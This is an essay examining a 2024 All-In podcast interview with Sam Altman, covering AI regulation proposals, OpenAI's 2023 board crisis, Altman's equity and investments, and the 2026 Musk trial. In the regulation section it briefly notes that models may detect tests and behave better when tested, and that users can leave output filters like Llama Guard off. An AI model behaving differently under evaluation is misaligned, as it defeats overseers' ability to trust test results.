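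Friedberg's description fits some federal proposals better. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an oversight body that would license advanced models and audit the companies that applied. Friedberg could also have pointed out that California's bill told developers not to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. The spring version made them certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury, though nobody knew how to establish safety reliably, so a cautious lawyer might have held back a harmless model. Amendments had softened these requirements by August. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), which supported the bill, explained that a developer would face civil penalties only after real harm or an imminent threat. But a court could still order the developer to fix a serious weakness before it went on selling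 the model.

The 12-month argument is stronger against fixed numbers than against laws in general. An agency also gets its powers from a law, or in Altman's proposal a treaty, and treaties are even slower to change than statutes. The sensible compromise is a law that sets the aim and lets officials update the numbers. SB 1047 ended up close to this, since a state agency was to reset the computing threshold from 2027.

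### Aircraft and Llama Guard

Altman compared good AI regulation to aircraft certification. Regulators put an aircraft through a set of safety tests before certifying it, he said, rather than reading all of its code. Friedberg agreed that this meant reviewing a model's output and not its insides.

Aircraft certification doesn't work that way. Test flights come late in a process in which the manufacturer must also submit its designs and calculations. For flight software, it must show how each requirement leads to particular pieces of code and how it has checked them. Regulators inspect the factory too. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why this matters. Its flight-control software could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing and had not fully understood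 the software. A close look at the design was more likely to reveal the flaw than another ordinary test flight. (The case is also a good example of how a regulator can come to depend on the company it regulates.)

Altman was right that reading weights one by one would achieve little, because nobody can yet work out from the numbers alone everything a model will do. But inspectors could also examine how the company trained the model, how it protects the weights from theft and whether it ran its own tests properly. Tests of output are also imperfect, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave better than they otherwise would.

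The analogy also undermines the agreement between the two men, though neither noticed. A government must certify an aircraft before it may carry passengers, and Friedberg had just objected to requiring the same kind of approval before release.

Palihapitiya followed up on Friedberg's question about how to get sensible rules. He described Meta's approach with Llama as letting the model be "as unfettered as possible" and putting a separate system, Llama Guard, around it, and asked whether that was the right way to solve the problem. Llama Guard is a second language model that reads the user's request and the first model's answer and labels each as safe or unsafe, so an app can block unsafe ones. Llama was less unfettered than he suggested, since Meta had also trained its chat versions to refuse dangerous requests.

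Altman did not mention Llama Guard in his reply. He said that things would go wrong with current models, but that he had no "catastrophic risk worries" about one at GPT-4's level and that there were many safe ways to release it. A separate filter works well for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the filter off. Under Altman's own standard, which is what a model is technically capable of, the agency would therefore have to test an open-weight model without the filter. A filter is a reasonable protection against everyday misuse, but it can't make a model safe to publish if the model could design a biological weapon.

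### Palihapitiya's own case for a regulator

Palihapitiya's question about what "regulate AI" means was neutral, but he had given his own answer a year earlier. In April 2023 he wrote on Twitter that AI would need an oversight body like those that approve drugs and aircraft, and that the Food and Drug Administration was the best model. Defending this against his co-hosts, he argued that without a new body of experts, Congress would pass a brittle law or the courts would stretch an old one, and judges would end up making technology policy. He wanted the companies that rent out computing power to run new AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, until the regulator was satisfied. He had used sandboxes to vet outside software at Facebook, and he thought such a check might take only weeks.

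Sacks replied that AI had no equivalent of a drug trial, so the regulator wouldn't know what to approve, and that founders with friends in Washington would do best. Friedberg said people could run the software in another country. Palihapitiya accepted that some small developers would have to slow down and thought the danger justified it.

He also called for federal oversight in a column for The Information, *The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, describing regulation as "a necessary and proven boundary condition of capitalism". The column probably dates from that spring, because by early May he was on a panel on AI regulation for The Information's subscribers, whose panelists had written for its opinion pages. On 19 May, the hosts of All-In (2023) discussed Altman's Senate testimony in an episode titled *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators*. Palihapitiya supported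 careful oversight, Sacks saw regulatory capture, and Friedberg thought that smaller and more widespread models would be hard to regulate.

Palihapitiya had proposed the strictest rules of the five people in the 2024 interview. His plan required approval before release, which SB 1047 did not, and it would have applied to small developers whom Altman's threshold would exempt. Calacanis's objection about start-ups is therefore a better argument against Palihapitiya's plan than against Altman's. Both plans rest on the idea that experts in an agency can keep up with the technology better than legislators can.

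Palihapitiya mentioned none of this to Altman. He didn't defend the idea of a government checkmark when Friedberg attacked it, and he left regulation out of his takeaways after the call. His question about Llama Guard may mean he had become more interested in protections that leave the model itself open, but one question is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

Sacks gained influence over AI regulation in January 2025, when he became President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. That October he accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", much the same charge he had made about Altman's testimony in 2023. The podcast had also taken a side on state laws, at least in its headlines. The title of All-In's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models* ends with "State AI Regulation Frenzy". In December 2025 Trump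 ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told Sacks to help draft a national law that would override many of them.

### Altman and OpenAI since the interview

OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should deal with the gravest risks. Wiener answered that he would prefer that too but Congress hadn't acted, and that Kwon hadn't criticised a single provision in his letter. Anthropic, which would also have been subject to the bill, had concluded that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

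After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on a new law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and does not require a yearly outside audit. Altman had wanted to avoid state laws, but this one is very different from the one Friedberg had feared.

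When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that badly designed regulation must not slow American AI down. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his call two years earlier for an agency to license and audit models. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful adopting a heavy-handed European system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, described Altman's performance as a "pivot to jingoism" and said Altman had acted as if AI carried no major risks.

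The best defence is that Altman had already opposed much of this. In the 2024 interview, before Trump's election and a year before the hearing, he worried about state laws, detailed statutes and "regulatory overreach". He said that even "a little too much" regulation would be a mistake. He wanted tests for only a few extremely powerful systems, while Cruz asked about a much broader regime. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he again said that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI.

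This works for the states and for international testing, but less well for the federal government. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for licences, which are a form of prior approval, and in 2024 he cited aircraft certification as a model. In 2025 he could have told Cruz that a broad system would be disastrous but that the most dangerous models should still need a licence. He had also warned All-In's listeners that doing too little was a mistake. Since then he and OpenAI have opposed particular rules much more effectively than they have promoted the agency, which still doesn't exist.

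## OpenAI's governance: the firing, Altman's equity and his outside deals

OpenAI's own board was the main check on the company, since no international agency was in place. The board had fired Altman in November 2023, and Palihapitiya asked him about it at minute 52. Altman wanted specific questions, so Calacanis asked what had happened, whether somebody had stabbed him in the back, and whether OpenAI had found AGI.

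### Altman's account of the firing

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel room for the Formula 1 weekend when the board fired him on a call. He had received a text the night before. After the call, so many people tried to reach him that his phone became unusable. He spent a few hours in what he called a "fugue state" and flew home in the afternoon. By evening he had decided to just do AGI research, and felt fairly happy about the future.

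The next morning a couple of directors spoke to Altman about coming back. He was upset and unsure, but realised that he loved the company and its people. The talks dragged on, and he started making other plans. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had been interim chief executive, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who held the job for about three days. Palihapitiya couldn't remember Shear's name and joked that he had lasted about as long as Anthony Scaramucci, who spent some ten days as White House communications director.

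Sacks asked how much of this was due to the "nonprofit board members". Altman replied that OpenAI had only a nonprofit board, that it "had gotten down to six people", and that it removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board and then fired Altman. Three directors had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced them, so the four directors who voted for the firing had a majority, which they would have missed by one vote on a board of nine.

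Altman said he had "never once doubted" the directors' integrity or their commitment to safe AGI, and he respected how seriously they took it. But he strongly disagreed with their decisions and didn't think they knew how to balance everything OpenAI had to get right.

Altman gave no reason for the firing. Sacks suggested a culture clash between directors who had only nonprofit experience and directors from start-ups. Altman said there had "always been culture clashes", but didn't finish the sentence. In the recap, Sacks told the others that there had clearly been a culture clash, but admitted that "we don't really know more than that".

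Sacks's theory fits the directors badly, because only one of the four who voted to remove Altman had made her career outside business. She was Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who founded Quora; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had earlier sold a start-up to Google; and Tasha McCauley, who had run technology companies.

### What directors and colleagues have said since

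Soon after the crisis, Palihapitiya predicted that the details would come out in "leak after leak after leak", according to All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks the hosts' forecasts. This was a fairly safe prediction, since hundreds of employees had lived through the events and several of the people involved had fallen out. It was correct, although some of the most important evidence came from public interviews and sworn testimony rather than leaks.

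Toner said on a podcast 18 days after the All-In interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she published a paper he disliked, he had tried to get her off the board by misleading other directors. According to Toner, two executives had also brought the board complaints about him, with screenshots.

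Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the firing, rejected her criticisms in The Economist. They pointed out that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already existed for months. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct didn't require them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

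The two accounts overlap more than this exchange suggests. Toner complained that the board couldn't rely on what Altman told it, which can be true even if no particular product was dangerous. Her complaint also matches the board's stated reason at the time, that he had not been "consistently candid".

Sutskever's evidence supports hers. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, he said he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Murati. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati, in video testimony shown to the jury in May 2026, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth.

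When Altman took the stand that month, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo began by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman said he wasn't aware of their testimony but didn't agree with it.

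Three of those four witnesses had voted to fire Altman, so they had their own decision to defend. Sutskever and Murati now run competing AI companies, and both had signed the staff letter demanding his return. But the four had different jobs and saw different things, and their complaints are similar, so a misunderstanding or a clash of cultures is hard to believe as the whole explanation. Altman told All-In's listeners that he trusted the directors' integrity, although they had fired him because they no longer trusted his.

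Palihapitiya's last question in the interview touched on the same problem, though he didn't present it that way. He asked whether OpenAI worked in small, fast, independent teams or planned centrally to "prevent some of these edge cases". Altman said it did coordinate a lot, but to concentrate its resources. DeepMind had divided its efforts among many teams, while OpenAI had put nearly the whole company to work on GPT-4. That is a good way to build an expensive model, but it also makes a few decisions at the top matter a great deal, and a board can check those decisions only if the chief executive reports them accurately.

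### Why Altman held no equity

Palihapitiya called OpenAI "the hottest company" and asked Altman why he had given up all claim to its value. Altman first replied, "I wish I had taken equity so I never had to answer this question". Sacks asked why the board didn't give him a large grant now. Palihapitiya suggested five percent, then asked why holding no equity had been so important at the start.

Altman said that having no equity in OpenAI was "nice from a motivation perspective", but that the main reason was the nonprofit's structure. The board needed a majority of disinterested directors, with no personal financial stake in the company's decisions. When OpenAI set up its profit-making subsidiary in 2019, it announced that only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary at any one time.

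The rule requiring a majority of disinterested directors would have prevented Altman from taking equity under the November 2023 board. Brockman and Sutskever held stakes, but Altman and the three outside directors did not, so four of the six directors were disinterested. If Altman had taken shares, only three would have been, one short of a majority.

But he made the choice years earlier, on a different board. The table shows how many directors would have been disinterested in each case.

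| Board | Directors | Disinterested, Altman without equity | Disinterested, Altman with equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 8 | 6, or 5 | 5, or 4 |
| November 2023 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| May 2024 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The lower figures for 2019 count Reid Hoffman as interested because his charitable foundation had invested in the subsidiary. Altman could have taken a stake then without ending the board's disinterested majority only if Hoffman didn't count as interested. The figures for May 2024 assume that none of the outside directors had a stake. On that assumption, the rule no longer prevented Altman from taking one when the hosts asked, and he didn't explain why he still had no shares. Even in 2023, adding one outside director would have solved the problem by making four of the seven directors disinterested.

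Altman's own finances also mattered so much to the old board because he was the fourth disinterested director out of six, and without him disinterested directors were not a majority. Toner said he had presented himself as independent without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested outside money in young AI companies. OpenAI said he had held the fund in his name only to get it started quickly and had no financial interest in it. OpenAI transferred control of it to someone else in March 2024. Even if OpenAI's account is right, Altman should have told the directors about the fund, because they needed to judge for themselves whether he had an interest in it.

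Palihapitiya then told Altman that having no equity, now that he was running a company, "creates these weird questions" about what he really wanted, and that people suspected an ulterior motive. Altman answered that people found it "deeply unimaginable" that someone might not need more money. Altman said that if he claimed to be trying to make a trillion dollars from OpenAI, everyone would have an easier time and he would face fewer conspiracy theories. He later repeated that he would take equity if he could go back, and said he would still do the job because he cared about AGI and found the work interesting.

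Altman, then, regretted having to explain himself, and he never said that he wanted the money. Palihapitiya's suspicion makes sense for an ordinary start-up, where investors want the boss to get rich only if they do. But OpenAI's directors had a duty to its mission, and a chief executive with billions of dollars in shares would have had a strong reason to put profit first. It was better for the mission that Altman had no equity, but this removed only one financial motive, and he had many other investments.

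### Devices, chips and divided loyalties

Calacanis then raised Altman's outside deals, listing his work with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer, his stake in the device maker Humane, "the orb" and the reported plan for chip factories. The orb is an eye scanner meant to prove that a user is a real person, made by Tools for Humanity, a company Altman co-founded. Calacanis had heard that the old board distrusted Altman because it couldn't tell which opportunities belonged to OpenAI and which to him, and he asked whether that was what had happened.

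Altman replied that device companies, "or if we were doing some chip fab company", were not personal projects and that OpenAI would get the equity. He didn't say whether the directors had distrusted him over his deals. After the call, Calacanis announced as "breaking news" that all those projects were part of OpenAI. This overstated what Altman had said, since he had spoken about devices and chips that were still at the planning stage and hadn't mentioned Humane or the orb, in which he had personal stakes.

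What he said about Ive's device proved largely right. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Ive's hardware company, io, for about $6.5 billion in stock. It already owned 23 percent of io, so it paid about $5 billion for the rest. Speak AI's *Bond crisis looming?* lists the purchase as the subject of a ten-minute segment on All-In that month. OpenAI did end up with the equity, but it had to buy most of it from Ive, his colleagues and other investors. A listener in 2024 could reasonably have expected OpenAI to own the venture from the start. The chip work also went to OpenAI, which announced in October 2025 that it was designing its own processors with Broadcom.

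Altman's other holdings are more awkward, because OpenAI has done or discussed business with some of the companies. In 2019 it signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a start-up in which he had invested. Six days after the All-In interview, OpenAI announced a data deal with Reddit, of which Altman was one of the largest shareholders. The next month the Wall Street Journal valued his investments at at least $2.8 billion, across more than 400 companies, and reported that OpenAI was discussing buying electricity from Helion, a fusion company he chaired. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which he had co-founded to connect brains to computers. OpenAI got only part of Merge, although it might well count as a device company.

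None of this shows that Altman cheated OpenAI. The company said that its chief operating officer led the Reddit deal and its independent directors approved it. The board had also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024, and Altman made many of these investments before OpenAI had any use for the companies. But he can profit when OpenAI does business with a company he partly owns, and he profits more if OpenAI pays too much. A chief executive who owned shares in OpenAI would lose something when it overpaid, but Altman has none. Calacanis had therefore found the most important weakness in Altman's answer about equity, and Altman addressed it only for future projects.

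### The exit agreements

A week after the interview, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, she wrote that anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity (equity they had already earned). For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars.

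Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a post on a discussion forum, objected that the issue was whether OpenAI had threatened to take it. It also pointed out that the equity consisted of "profit participation units", so employees needed permission to sell them as well as the right to keep them.

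Vox then published documents that made his apology harder to accept. A termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. Altman himself had signed the incorporation papers for the company that held employees' equity, and those papers gave the company broad power to cancel it. He may not have read them closely, and it is hard to prove what he knew. OpenAI dropped the provision and told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism.

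*All-In E180* (All-In Podcast Summary, 2024) outlines the 24 May episode in which the hosts discussed the matter. They also covered the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice resembled hers, and the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the team working on controlling future, much more capable AI. Leike said that safety had taken a "backseat to shiny products". The summary doesn't identify which host made which point, so nothing in it can be credited to Palihapitiya.

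The agreements help to explain why so little was known in May 2024 about the firing. Former employees who could have described how Altman ran OpenAI stood to lose a fortune by criticising him. Palihapitiya had treated equity as a clue to Altman's motives, but it also gave these former employees a reason to keep quiet.

### The proposed stake and the restructuring

In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman 7 percent of the company as part of a change to a more conventional structure. The stake would have been worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. Altman told staff that talk of a "giant equity stake" was not true, which did not rule out a smaller one. Taylor, the board's chairman, said the directors had discussed whether to give Altman equity but had not settled on a figure.

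When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Altman received no shares. OpenAI valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake at roughly $130 billion. That put the whole company at about $500 billion, so a 7 percent stake would have been worth $35 billion.

Altman took no stake in the restructuring, which is the best evidence for what he told Palihapitiya. The company had just redistributed its ownership, investors wanted him to stay, and surely Sacks was not the only one who thought he deserved a grant. If Altman had secretly wanted a stake, he would probably have taken one then. But he could still receive shares later, and a large grant might have made it harder to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as the restructuring required.

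### The Musk trial

Musk's lawsuit, which the hosts had left out of the interview, came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI toward profit without telling him (Fortune, 2026). He wanted Altman removed and as much as $180 billion paid to the nonprofit (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI answered that Musk was a competitor seeking revenge. Altman testified that Musk had never opposed a for-profit company and had at first demanded 90 percent of its equity.

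Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Altman had given the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and later gave employees equity interests of his own, worth "a multiple of that". Musk had given about $38 million of the $1 billion he first pledged. Altman also confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up funder he used to run.

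Molo contrasted this with Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, when he said, "I have no equity in OpenAI," and did not mention the indirect interest. OpenAI disclosed that interest on its website later that year, well before the All-In interview, explaining that a Y Combinator fund had made a small investment before Altman joined full time. His Senate answer was true of shares he held directly, but a senator would have taken it to mean that he had no financial interest at all, an impression he could have corrected with one more sentence.

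Altman's comments on All-In were less vulnerable to this attack. He told the hosts that he wished he had taken equity, which implies that he had none, but he didn't repeat his flat statement to the Senate. He also didn't mention the Y Combinator interest, although Palihapitiya's question about his motives gave him an obvious chance to. That interest was probably too small to affect his decisions. His larger investments mattered more. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Musk's lawyers questioned him about those as well, and calls the cross-examination a much-needed win for Musk.

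It didn't win Musk the case. The jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late, which left open whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity and whether Altman had deceived his old board.
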